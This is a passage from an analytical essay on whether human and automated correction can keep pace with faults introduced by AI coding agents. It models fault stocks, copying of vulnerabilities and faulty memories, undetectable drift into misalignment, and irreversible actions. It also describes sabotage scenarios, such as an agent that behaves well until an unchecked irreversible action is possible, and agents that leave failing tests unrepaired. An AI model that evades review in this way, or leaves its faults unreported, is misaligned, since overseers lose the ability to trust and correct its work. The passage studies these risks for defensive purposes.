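which is 6 a day at first, 3 on day 90 and 1.5 on day 450. If nothing removed harmful changes, the stock would still pass 400 on about day 104. With the earlier removal rate of 2.16% a day, it peaks at about 144 around day 80 and falls to 82 by the end of the year. Removal without retraining would let it rise towards 278.

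Software teams already have good tools for repair. Version control records every saved version of the code, including who changed what and when. A programmer can use it to undo a single change months later, unless other work now depends on that change. Automatic tests check each proposed change before it takes effect, and after fixing a fault the team can add a test that would catch it if it came back.

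Together these tools also make faults easier to find. If a test passes on an old version and fails on today's, running it on the version halfway between shows which half of the changes contains the fault. Repeating this finds the faulty change among 10,000 in at most 14 runs of the test.

A rollback returns the whole system to an earlier version, even if nobody has located the fault. Rolling the company's code and notes back by a week would remove the roughly 40 harmful changes from that week, but also the useful work of 70,000 episodes. To limit this loss, many teams release a new version to a small share of users first and roll it back if something goes wrong.

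In terms of the earlier models, tests raise the catch probability, the halving search shortens the correction delay, and rollback raises correction capacity. Agents can write tests and repair faults too, so capacity could grow with the number of episodes instead of staying fixed. Reviewing a random sample of actions can in principle correct failures spread over many actions, because a common failure will turn up in the sample.

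If correction keeps up, the share of changes that staff later revert should stay stable as agents do more of the work, though it would also stay stable if nobody noticed the faults. None of these tools can recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again, so the engineering case weakens as agents more often take actions that cannot be undone.

### An imperfect training objective

Christiano's proof assumes that training can measure the true value of each decision. He concedes that it can't, partly because some consequences take years to appear. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version of the bound that allows for errors:

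ρk√T + ρε′T

ε′ is the share of decisions that the AI still gets wrong even after the best possible training. The added term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss never falls below ρε′. If ε′ were 0.1%, the company's agents could make 10 bad decisions a day no matter how long people kept retraining them.

Even if AI agents keep making harmful changes at a steady rate, removal can still keep the number that remain below a limit. But people have to notice a fault to repair it deliberately, and in review they may miss the same kinds of faults they missed when they designed the training.

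Buhl and colleagues try to design the agent's environment so that it can tolerate the remaining errors. Their hypothetical agent does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. After it has worked for perhaps 12 hours and sent back a paper, the operators reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues are concerned about deliberate sabotage, which they assume would take several bad actions, more than the agent could manage in one run. Without the reset, errors could build up from one run to the next. They say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. A company that uses coding agents could not copy this arrangement completely, because it wants the agents' edits to last.

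### Edits that outlive retraining

Retraining changes what an agent will do next but doesn't undo its past edits. Kim and colleagues consider a coding agent in a workspace that keeps its earlier edits. They prove that in such a system, ordinary regret can be zero while the agent does almost as badly as possible. Suppose the agent has T tasks, and its first choice breaks the workspace so badly that every later task fails. On each later task, no other choice would have done better in the broken workspace, so ordinary regret is zero. But the agent has failed T − 1 more tasks than one that chose correctly from the start.

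Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that nearly all learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Christiano's definition avoids this assumption because ρ includes lasting damage. But his bound is useful only if ρ is small, and retraining does not make it small.

Other guarantees deal with persistence by requiring the influence of past decisions to fade. In *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022) prove a regret bound that grows as √(HT) over T rounds, where H measures how strongly and for how long past decisions affect present losses. If a constant share μ of that influence disappears each round, H is roughly 1/μ², so halving μ roughly quadruples H. If influence fades as slowly as in the earlier example, where 60/(60 + t) of harmful changes remain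 after t days, H is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the learner knows how past decisions carry over, which is unrealistic for a large code base.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that repair is what makes the effects of past decisions fade. A retrained agent could also review and correct its predecessor's edits, though someone would have to tell it to.

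Another reply is to prevent the worst edits. Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a human mentor what to do when it meets an unfamiliar situation. They prove that its average performance can approach the mentor's while it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, even if some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The improvement can also be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, their bound on the agent's total loss relative to the mentor grows as T^(21/22) over T decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss after a million decisions is still about 53% of its initial level.

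### Many small changes

Christiano illustrates his warning about tiny changes by imagining a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Even there, he says, AI could cause enormous trouble if people did not understand the pieces. In the interview with Filan, he compared people in such a future to a rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. Eventually, he said, the AI systems might become powerful enough to stop people from reversing the changes.

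His answer is to look for a better training objective. If people could judge each small step well, retraining would correct the AI long before the steps added up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues propose debate for this purpose. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who wins, which should expose hidden flaws. But they acknowledge that debate might miss errors that are harmful only in combination. Version control has a similar weakness. It can restore any earlier version of a system, but somebody has to know which version was still sound.

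## The view that harmful changes outrun correction

Version control, tests and retraining work on faults that somebody has noticed. People who expect harmful changes to outrun correction worry about faults that pass every check, faults that agents copy before anyone finds them, and repairs that come too late to undo a fault's effects. The evidence for these three problems varies widely.

### What the checks leave behind

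In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider an AI agent that starts out aligned and is then modified many times, while its developers correct whatever looks wrong. Correction returns the agent to its starting point, from which it can drift again, but any drift that the tests miss remains. Over many rounds, the tests therefore select for misalignment they cannot detect. The argument concerns agents whose aims change, so it covers deliberate misbehaviour as well as mistakes.

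A toy version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents and that 10% of the aligned ones drift in each period. The company catches 95% of these drifts and resets the agents. The other 5% are undetectable and permanent. An aligned agent then has a 0.5% chance per period of becoming undetectably misaligned, and the share of such agents after n periods is

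1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This is about 5% after 10 periods, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. Meanwhile, the company's records would look encouraging. The company would catch 95 agents in the first period but only 58 in the hundredth, because fewer aligned agents would be left to drift.

The result depends heavily on the word "permanent". If the company replaced a random 5% of its agents with fresh copies in each period, whatever their test results, the undetectably misaligned share would level off at about 9%. The result also depends on the tests staying fixed and unreliable, as in Clymer and colleagues' hypothesis, so developers could slow the drift by improving them. If the undetectable share of drifts halved every 20 periods, the share of undetectably misaligned agents would never exceed about 14%. The toy version also leaves out anything that pulls agents back towards alignment.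 For example, an agent that still shared its developers' aims might notice its values changing and report it.

Tests could also get worse. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a conceptual paper on agent-written software, argues that supervisors gradually stop understanding the code and so become less able to notice further drift. If the undetectable share of drifts rose steadily from 5% to 15% over the 100 periods, about 63% of the agents would end up undetectably misaligned.

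Nobody has measured these rates for agents with bad aims. For ordinary faults, some evidence suggests that undetected problems matter less than the argument implies. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared what later agents achieved on code that earlier agents had changed. When the earlier code had passed its tests, the researchers could not detect any extra difficulty. Most of the extra difficulty came from test failures that earlier agents had left behind. Later agents almost never repaired these failures, which compounded over a series of tasks. Anyone who ran the tests could see the failures, so they persisted through neglect rather than concealment. However, this measure would miss a security hole that did not stop the next agent from finishing its task.

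### Faults that agents copy

The earlier equation for the stock assumed that harmful changes do not multiply. But an agent often learns how to do a task from the code and notes around it, and it may copy their faults. If each harmful change gives rise to r new ones a day, then

dS/dt = λ + rS − μS

As long as r is smaller than μ, the stock still has a ceiling, now λ/(μ − r). If r is larger, the stock follows

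S(t) = λ/(r − μ) × (e^((r − μ)t) − 1)

and grows exponentially, even though the inflow of original faults is steady. The table applies this to the invented company, with its inflow of 6 harmful changes a day and its removal rate of 2.16% a day.

| Copying rate r | Stock after a year | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 278 | 278 |
| 1% a day | 512 | 519 |
| 2% a day | about 1,670 | about 3,860 |
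| 3% a day | about 14,800 | no limit |

A copying rate of 1% a day cancels out the staff's repairs, which remove 1% of the stock a day. At 2%, the stock after a year is still less than half its eventual level, so the company might not realise how close it was to losing control. At 3%, the existing stock would double every 82 days for as long as agents kept copying it, even if they stopped making original faults.

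The best evidence that agents copy faults in code comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took open-source C and C++ projects and removed a stretch of code that had once contained a memory-safety bug, which can let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Agents then had to fill the gap from a short description. For each of 20 tasks, the researchers prepared two versions of the project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. They tested each completed project by running it on an input known to trigger the original bug.

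All five models did worse when the similar code was insecure, with the share of secure results falling by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%. When the researchers asked three of the models to explain their vulnerable code, about three quarters of the explanations cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. These were ordinary mistakes by agents trying to do the task, though the same process could spread a fault that someone had planted.

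The effect was much weaker when agents did not need the surrounding code. In another 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held several unrelated ones. When the existing applications were insecure, they lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with an empty folder. Agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to their task.

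Instructions helped only partly. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them to write secure code, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

A model can copy a bug even when the project contains no example of it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models on completing bug-prone code, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to historical ones. The models may have learned some of these from their training data.

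Sun and colleagues tested only a single step, so their results don't give a copying rate directly, but they do allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the company's code performs some risky operation in 100 places, that 10 of these are insecure, and that agents add one new place a day. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce secure code 9% of the time in secure surroundings and 58% of the time in insecure ones. If the risk rises in a straight line with the share of insecure examples, the 10 insecure places raise the risk for each new place by 4.9 percentage points. They would then produce 0.049 copies a day, and dividing by 10 gives an r of about 0.49% a day.

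This is well below the company's removal rate. For r to reach 3%, agents would have to expand this kind of code by about 6% a day, which is more plausible in a young project than an established one. On the same assumptions, if nobody repaired anything, the insecure share would settle at about 18%, twice the rate in clean surroundings. But some harmful changes may be much harder to remove. If such changes disappeared at only 0.5% a day, copying would almost cancel removal.

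### Copying through memory

Stored memories could spread faults faster than code does, because one wrong note can influence every task that retrieves it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding which past work an agent should save as examples. It used three agents, mostly running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

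| What the agent saves | Health-record questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that an AI judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matches the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything made two of the agents clearly worse than saving nothing new, because they repeated errors from the examples they retrieved. Saving only correct work made all three better, but this requires knowing the right answers, and a company that already knew them would have little need for the agent. An AI judge was not a reliable substitute. On the driving tasks, saving only the work the judge approved gave worse results than saving nothing new.

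A wrong note can also continue to affect an agent after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. When an agent follows a faulty rule in its memory, the system saves a record of what the agent did. Deleting the rule leaves those records in place, along with any rules already derived from them. When the agent later draws new lessons from its records, it may arrive at the same faulty rule again.

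Wang and colleagues split the risk into three parts. The agent must draw on records made under a faulty rule, it must derive another faulty rule from them, and the system must accept that rule into memory. If the chances of these steps were, to use invented figures, 50%, 40% and 50%, a tenth of attempts to derive a rule would add a faulty one this way. If the system rejected every faulty rule before storing it, no new ones would enter memory, even if agents kept producing them.

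Their main experiments used simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. One comparison tested two models on two kinds of task. In all four combinations, agents scored 3 to 28 percentage points higher when they discarded their rules after each task and kept only the records. An existing method that pruned the lowest-scoring rules every two rounds did worse than a simple store of rules in four of six comparisons, though the two methods also differed in other ways.

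These results show that stored rules can hurt performance, but not that the errors multiply. Wang and colleagues called a rule suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often. In most of the six settings they checked, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves. But a rule may have met that definition because agents retrieved it for harder tasks, and the researchers warn that their figures do not establish cause and effect or a growth rate. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong rules reduced success from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task.

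### Repairs that come too late

If a harmful change is being copied, it takes more work to correct the later it is found, because repairing the original leaves the copies in place. If the change and its copies each produce new copies at 3% a day, and nobody removes any, there will be about 1.5 copies on average after 30 days and about 14 after 90.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues more broadly that the behaviour of agents that change themselves depends on five layers, and that a change in one layer can cause changes in others. The difficulty score in the table is Tallam's rough guide to how hard each layer is to govern. It goes up if the layer changes often, strongly affects behaviour or is hard to reverse, and goes down if people can easily see the changes. Tallam chose the inputs as illustrations and did not measure them.

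| Layer | What it contains | How visible changes are | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's basic knowledge and abilities | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| Post-training | Trained habits, such as when to refuse a request | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-description | Files that tell the agent what it is like and how to act | High | 0.02 |
| Memory | Saved notes and past interactions | Medium | 0.61 |
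| Weight changes | Updates to the model itself while it is in use | Very low | 0.90 |

The self-description changes most often but scores lowest because people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. However, a change can have lasting effects before anyone reverses it. Suppose somebody edits an agent's self-description to favour quick decisions, and for two weeks the agent saves notes about which quick decisions went well. When a reviewer restores the old description, the notes remain and still push the agent towards hasty decisions. Tallam calls this a ratchet, because reversing the visible change no longer reverses its effects.

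Tallam concludes that people should review an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. Taken literally, this could make reviews too infrequent. If an agent's weights change once a month and its memory changes every hour, hundreds of memory updates would take effect between monthly reviews. A safer reading is that each layer needs review at its own pace, which Tallam's more detailed advice also suggests.

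### The experiment on reversing an edit

Tallam tested the ratchet using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with two self-descriptions. One told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the other to be concise and decisive. In the memory phase, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted fast answers with few caveats, and it decided whether to save them.

The agent then had to advise on five matters that called for judgment: a security patch with incomplete data, an odd payment request, a message to a customer after a possible data breach, a vague clause in a contract, and a barely tested fix for a live system. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

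| Condition | Decisive trait | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the careful description brought the decisive trait down only from 7.0 to 5.4, against a baseline of 2.0. The share of the shift that remained was

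(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

This is a small test by a single author, with five tasks, an old model, and a judge model from the same family. Tallam did not try restoring the description and deleting the memory together, which would presumably have undone the whole shift, since the model would have received the same input as at the start. So the experiment shows that an incomplete rollback can fail, but not that the change was hard to reverse. The saved messages were also explicit requests for speed, and one asked the agent to remember the preference. An agent that still acts on them may just be doing what its user wants.

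Tallam's follow-up used two other small models, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and 240 answers. The memory held 50 general technical questions and answers that did not ask for speed. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the baseline answer, instead of using a judge. After the original description was restored, the answers were on average about 78% as far from the baseline as before for one model and 80% for the other. But any extra text in a model's input can change its answers, and the follow-up again did not test restoring the description and deleting the memory together. Tallam acknowledges that the follow-up cannot show that memory caused the difference.

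### AI tools that speed up correction

The strongest argument against the pessimistic view is that AI can speed up correction as well as production. For example, agents can often recognise copied faults. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in about 70% of cases. Unless asked, they warned of the flaw in only 0% to 12% of their final messages about vulnerable code, depending on the model. Routinely asking agents to check their code might therefore catch many faults with little effort.

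If the invented company has a copying rate of 3% a day and adds a self-review that catches and fixes 70% of both original and copied faults, the inflow falls from 6 to 1.8 faults a day and the copying rate falls to 0.9%. The stock of faults then levels off at about 143 instead of growing without limit. This is probably optimistic, because Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agents could fix the flaws. They also asked only about code known to be vulnerable, so their result does not show how many false alarms a company would face.

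Old faults seem harder to find than new ones. *PROBE* (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and were fixed by maintainers over the next 18 months. Coding agents asked to audit a whole project found fewer than 1% of them. With specially designed supporting software, the best setup found 20.8%. These figures understate the agents' usefulness because the agents also found other real bugs. Still, they missed most of the bugs that maintainers chose to fix, so AI tools may do more to reduce the inflow of new faults than to clear old ones.

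Agents copy good code too. In the web application tasks, secure neighbouring code raised the share of results that were both correct and secure by 4.4 percentage points on average, even though nobody had told the agents to look at it. Repairing an insecure pattern therefore removes a fault and gives later agents a better example to follow. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new work.

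## The view that irreversible steps decide the outcome

Finding and repairing faults faster helps only while the damage can still be repaired. People who think irreversible steps decide the outcome therefore care less about whether repairs keep up with new faults on average.

An agent can do irreparable damage in a single act, such as sending confidential records to a stranger. Damage can also become irreparable gradually, if faults that people could have repaired one by one build up until the system's bad state sustains itself. People cannot undo the leak later, but they can stop the build-up if they repair faults early enough.

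### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee develop the argument about single acts in most mathematical detail. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the money the bank will not recover and by the amount owed. For an AI agent this becomes

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is the number of records, accounts or systems that the action can affect. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share of it that people cannot reverse. People can reverse harm only if they notice it in time and their repair works.

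Suppose an agent has access to three databases, each of which would cost $1 million to lose, and it deletes all three in one episode in a million. If staff notice in time in 80% of cases and can restore the data in 90% of those, they recover 72% of the loss on average. The expected harm is then 84 cents per episode, compared with $3 if nobody has kept a backup.

Multiplying averages this way works only if the three factors are unrelated. An attacker who takes over an agent can make it act harmfully, suppress the logs and widen its access at once. In a simulated financial deployment, Nagaraj and Lee found that the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks affected 3% of episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulation shows only that the simple formula underestimates the loss, not by how much.

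Banks hold capital to absorb unexpected losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no similar buffer against irreversible harm, because no reserve can make a stolen dataset private again. A company could still pay compensation, which may be enough when the loss is purely financial.

### What the theorem assumes

Their theorem concerns the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes, a measure that economists call expected shortfall. In their example, a company wants to keep this average below $2,500. An irreversible catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and occurs in up to 0.59% of episodes. Catastrophes then make up 59% of the worst 1%, and the average loss there is at least

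$50,000 × 0.0059/0.01 = $29,500

Repairing every other fault cannot bring this below $2,500. To lower it further, the company has to prevent the catastrophes, for instance by never giving its agents the permission needed to cause them. A designer can do this calculation before anyone builds the agent.

The theorem assumes that review cannot stop the catastrophic action, and much of its conclusion follows from that assumption, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. If review stops a share q of catastrophes before they happen, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q, and review can partly replace prevention.

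Review alone, however, would have to stop more than 98% of catastrophes to bring the average loss in the worst 1% below $2,500. That average was about $148,000, because many of the simulated catastrophes cost well over $50,000. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a less simplified simulation in which reviewers could block some irreversible actions. About 660 catastrophes per million sessions still got through, however much review the company added.

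Review and prevention differ partly in timing. One of their suggestions for prevention is to send irreversible actions through a separate channel with its own authorisation. If a person authorises the actions, the channel is also a form of review. It works as prevention because the agent has to wait for an answer, whereas a reviewer who reads the logs an hour later can only find out what happened.

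### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that an agent carries out through software, from customers' use of Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of all the calls.

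Both figures are uncertain because Claude did the labelling and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In their checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The figure for irreversible actions is sensitive to small errors. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.8% of reversible actions as irreversible, the figure would be the same even if the sample contained no irreversible actions.

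The sample also covers only one provider. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in a row. Anthropic could not link calls into sessions, so the researchers judged each action separately. This method could miss irreversible harm that takes two steps, such as deleting a backup and then the original.

The two headline figures don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a human in the loop. If the proportion was the same as for other actions, about 0.2% of all actions were both irreversible and unsupervised. The figures cover ordinary use, and most of the irreversible actions were presumably what the user wanted. The researchers could not separate real use from tests, and they suspect many of the riskiest actions were tests.

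Claude Code users check less in advance as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is a sensible way to supervise reversible edits, but interrupting an agent cannot unsend an email.

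### One chance in ten million

At the invented company, suppose that each of the 10,000 daily episodes consists of 100 actions. The agents then take a million actions a day, and at Anthropic's rate 8,000 of them are irreversible. Let each irreversible action have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster. That last number is pure invention. The expected number of disasters in a year is

8,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.292

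and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.292), or about 25%. Over ten years it is 95%.

In the earlier example, the stock of harmful changes added a risk of about 10% a year. If this risk is independent of the 25% risk from irreversible steps, the combined risk is about 33%. Staff who repaired every harmful change immediately would lower it only to 25%. In practice the two risks are linked, because a missing permission check makes later actions more dangerous. Good repair would therefore also lower the chance that each action causes a disaster, though nobody knows by how much.

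The table shows how other changes would affect the 25%.

| Change | Risk of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Agents take twice as many actions | 44% |
| Reviewers check 73% of irreversible actions in advance and catch half of the disastrous ones | 17% |
| Reviewers check all of them in advance and catch 90% of the disastrous ones | 2.9% |
| Agents lose the ability to take 90% of irreversible actions | 2.9% |
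| Every irreversible action stays reversible for 30 days | 3.6% |

Checking 8,000 actions a day at one minute each would take 133 hours, or about 17 full-time reviewers. Checking all million actions would take more than 2,000 reviewers. The company can therefore afford to review actions in advance only if it can tell which ones are irreversible. The work would also be tedious. Reviewers would see about ten million harmless requests for each disastrous one, and they might well start approving everything.

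The last row describes a company that delays irreversible steps, for example by moving deleted files to a bin and emptying it after 30 days. The row is based on the assumption that staff notice half of the disastrous actions within ten days, half of the rest in the next ten, and so on, which leaves one in eight unnoticed when the bin is emptied. The delay gives staff time to undo an action before it becomes permanent, but it doesn't work for a payment that has to arrive the same day.

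The calculation treats disasters as independent. Agents often run on the same model, so a bad update could make hundreds of them go wrong in the same way on the same day. If disasters came ten at a time but the average number per year stayed the same, the chance of having any in a year would fall to 2.9%. Nagaraj and Lee found a related effect for recoverable losses in their simulation. A single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 against severe losses. With 256 agents, the reserve per agent fell to $153 if they were independent, but only to $782 if they shared a model.

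Assuming that every action has the same chance of causing a disaster makes more sense for mistakes than for sabotage. An agent that wanted to cause a disaster could behave well for months and wait for a chance to take an irreversible action that nobody would check. The risk from such an agent depends more on how many dangerous actions it could take than on how many it normally takes.

The company would need a long time to learn from experience that the agents were safe. To conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster is below one in ten million per irreversible action, it would need about 30 million such actions without a disaster, which would take ten years. If the true chance were one in ten million, a disaster would almost certainly happen within those ten years.

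### Why some lakes stay green

Ecologists have a well-tested model of how a system can get stuck in a bad state. Fertiliser and waste water carry phosphorus into a shallow lake, where it feeds algae. At some point the lake changes from clear to murky green, and reducing the phosphorus to its level just before the change does not make the water clear again.

According to the survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), the model in its present form dates from Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, then used it to study what happens when several communities share a lake. In their notation,

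dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, a is the inflow from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, for example by sedimentation or outflow. Without the last term, this would be the earlier equation for the stock of harmful changes, with a in place of λ and b in place of μ. The last term is phosphorus that the lake bed releases back into the water. It is small when x is small, rises steeply at intermediate values of x, and then levels off.

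Suppose that all inflow stops, so that a = 0. For the lake to stay green, the release from the lake bed has to balance the losses, which requires

b = x/(1 + x²)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1/2. If b is above 1/2, losses exceed the release at every level, and the lake eventually clears. If b is below 1/2, the equation has two solutions. For b = 0.4 they are x = 0.5 and x = 2. A lake that starts below 0.5 clears, but one that starts above 0.5 moves to 2 and stays there, even though no more phosphorus is flowing in.

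At higher values of b the lake can recover, though it may need a large cut in inflow. The release curve has a maximum slope of 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is greater than this, extra phosphorus always raises the losses by more than it raises the release, so the lake has only one steady state for each level of inflow and changes smoothly. If b is between 1/2 and 0.65, the same inflow can leave the lake clear or green, depending on its history. Mäler and colleagues work out the case b = 0.6, and the other rows follow from the same equation.

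| Loss rate b | Inflow at which a clear lake turns green | Inflow at which it clears again | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.55 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 43% |
| 0.51 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 0.042 | none | no cut is enough |

Real lakes can be slow to recover after pollution is cut. In 1973, a new treatment plant at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota cut the phosphorus flowing into the lake by 80%. The lake still lacked oxygen in 1981 because its bed was still releasing phosphorus, according to a case summary by Meyers.

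With b at 0.6 and a particular weight on clean water, Mäler and colleagues find that the best inflow for the communities together is 0.1, only 2% below the level at which the lake turns green. If two communities each choose their own inflow without coordinating, the lake may stay clear at a total inflow of 0.101 or turn green at 0.211, where both are much worse off. Teams that share a code base could face the same problem if each gets the full benefit of its own agents' output but bears only part of the harm from their faults.

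### Whether software could tip in the same way

A code base would behave like the lake only if existing faults produced new ones, slowly at first and then much faster once there were enough of them. This might happen when agents copy existing code. An agent that sees one insecure example among twenty sound ones may ignore it, but if most examples are insecure, it may take them for the project's normal style. Failing tests could have a similar effect. One failure attracts attention, but when hundreds of tests fail every day, people may stop looking and miss new faults.

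Staff may also become overworked. If they spend all day on emergencies, they have no time to review new changes, and their hurried repairs to tangled code may add new faults.

The experiments on copied bugs and faulty memories do not show whether such a threshold exists. Sun and colleagues compared secure surroundings with insecure ones, but finding a threshold would require tests at many levels in between. The lake model is therefore an analogy for software, and its parameters there are unknown.

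Invented parameters can illustrate tipping. Suppose the company's existing faults produce up to 60 new ones a day, and 30 a day when the stock is 1,670. With the usual inflow of 6 faults a day and removal rate of 2.16% a day, a = 0.1 and b = 0.6. The stock would then settle at about 557 if it started below 835, and at about 1,670 if it started above 835.

A company at the lower level might see nothing unusual for years. But one bad week that added 300 faults would push the stock of faults past 835, and it would keep rising afterwards to 1,670. If inflow instead rose from 6 to 6.2 a day, the lower level would disappear, and the company would have to cut inflow to less than 5.4 a day to restore it. A 1% fall in the removal rate would have about the same effect as that rise. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) reports that ecosystems usually lose resilience before such a switch, although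 many kinds of event can trigger it.

There may be some warning before a system tips. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* describes simulations in which the amount of phosphorus began to vary more before a lake tipped. A company could watch for wider swings in its number of known faults, though these would also appear if people changed how hard they looked for faults.

A company can restore last year's version of its code, which nobody can do with a lake. In the example, any clean-up that brought the stock below 835 would let it fall back to 557, even if inflow stayed the same. The lake with b = 0.4 is irreversible only in the sense that cutting inflow is not enough to restore it. Mäler and colleagues mention that releasing certain fish can change b and restore such a lake. A tipped code base would be beyond repair only if cutting inflow, rollback and large-scale repair had all failed.

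### Points of no return

A rollback needs a clean copy to restore. Suppose the company makes a backup every day and deletes each one after 90 days. A harmful change that goes unnoticed for longer than that will be in every backup. At a constant removal rate of 2.16% a day, about 14% of harmful changes, or 315 a year, last that long. If the company kept backups for a year instead, only about one a year would outlast them.

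That improvement depends heavily on the rate being constant. In the earlier example with the same average lifetime, 95% of harmful changes lasted a week and the other 5% lasted 795 days. About 110 changes a year would then outlast the backups, whether the company kept backups for 90 days or a year.

A programmer can often correct the current version of a program directly, but that does not repair data the program has already changed. If an agent has been rounding customers' balances wrongly for a year, the company would need a clean copy or a record of every transaction to restore the right balances.

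Other damage can't be fully undone because somebody else holds a copy. An agent may publish a faulty package that other firms install, or post customer data on a public page. The company can ask people to delete what they downloaded, but it cannot make them. If 50 strangers have a copy and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 0.5%. Changing a leaked password is easier and stops further access, but does nothing about files an intruder has already read.

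A harmful change can also become too much work to reverse because other things have come to depend on it. For example, if an agent changes how a shared database stores dates, five more programs might start to use the new format each month. If each program takes two days to convert back, undoing the change takes 10 days of work after one month and 240 after two years. When the change becomes irreversible then depends on how much work a company is willing to do to undo it. An agent's memory can also come to depend on a change, as in Tallam's experiment, where notes preserved most of an effect after the original instructions were restored.

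Finally, the people or records needed for rebuilding may be gone. Suppose three employees understand an old billing system and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If nobody trains a successor, the chance that all three have left after five years is about 30%. This can happen without an AI agent doing anything harmful, but a company that relies on agents for maintenance may not notice that it can no longer maintain the system without them. Similarly, a company that deletes its logs to save space may later be unable to work out which records an agent changed.

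### Limits set by a count and by a share

Some of these limits depend on the number of harmful changes or acts, and others on the proportion of the system that they affect. Suppose that the company's code has 100,000 functions, of which 278 are faulty. The code then grows to a million functions, and the number of faulty ones grows in proportion, to 2,780. If staff can cope with at most 400 faults, the company has passed its limit. If trouble starts only when 1% of functions are faulty, the company is still within its limit, because the share remains below 0.3%.

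A company that tracks only faults per thousand functions would miss the first kind of trouble. If it tracked only the number of faults, it would miss a rise in the share of functions that are faulty. For example, deleting 80,000 sound functions that it no longer used would leave the number of faults at 278 but raise the faulty share to 1.4%.

A single irreversible act is the extreme case of a count limit, because one is already too many. Being able to survive one disaster would help a great deal. At 0.292 expected disasters a year, the chance of at least one is 25%, but the chance of two or more is 3.5%. If the number of actions grew tenfold, however, the chance of two or more disasters in a year would rise to 79%.

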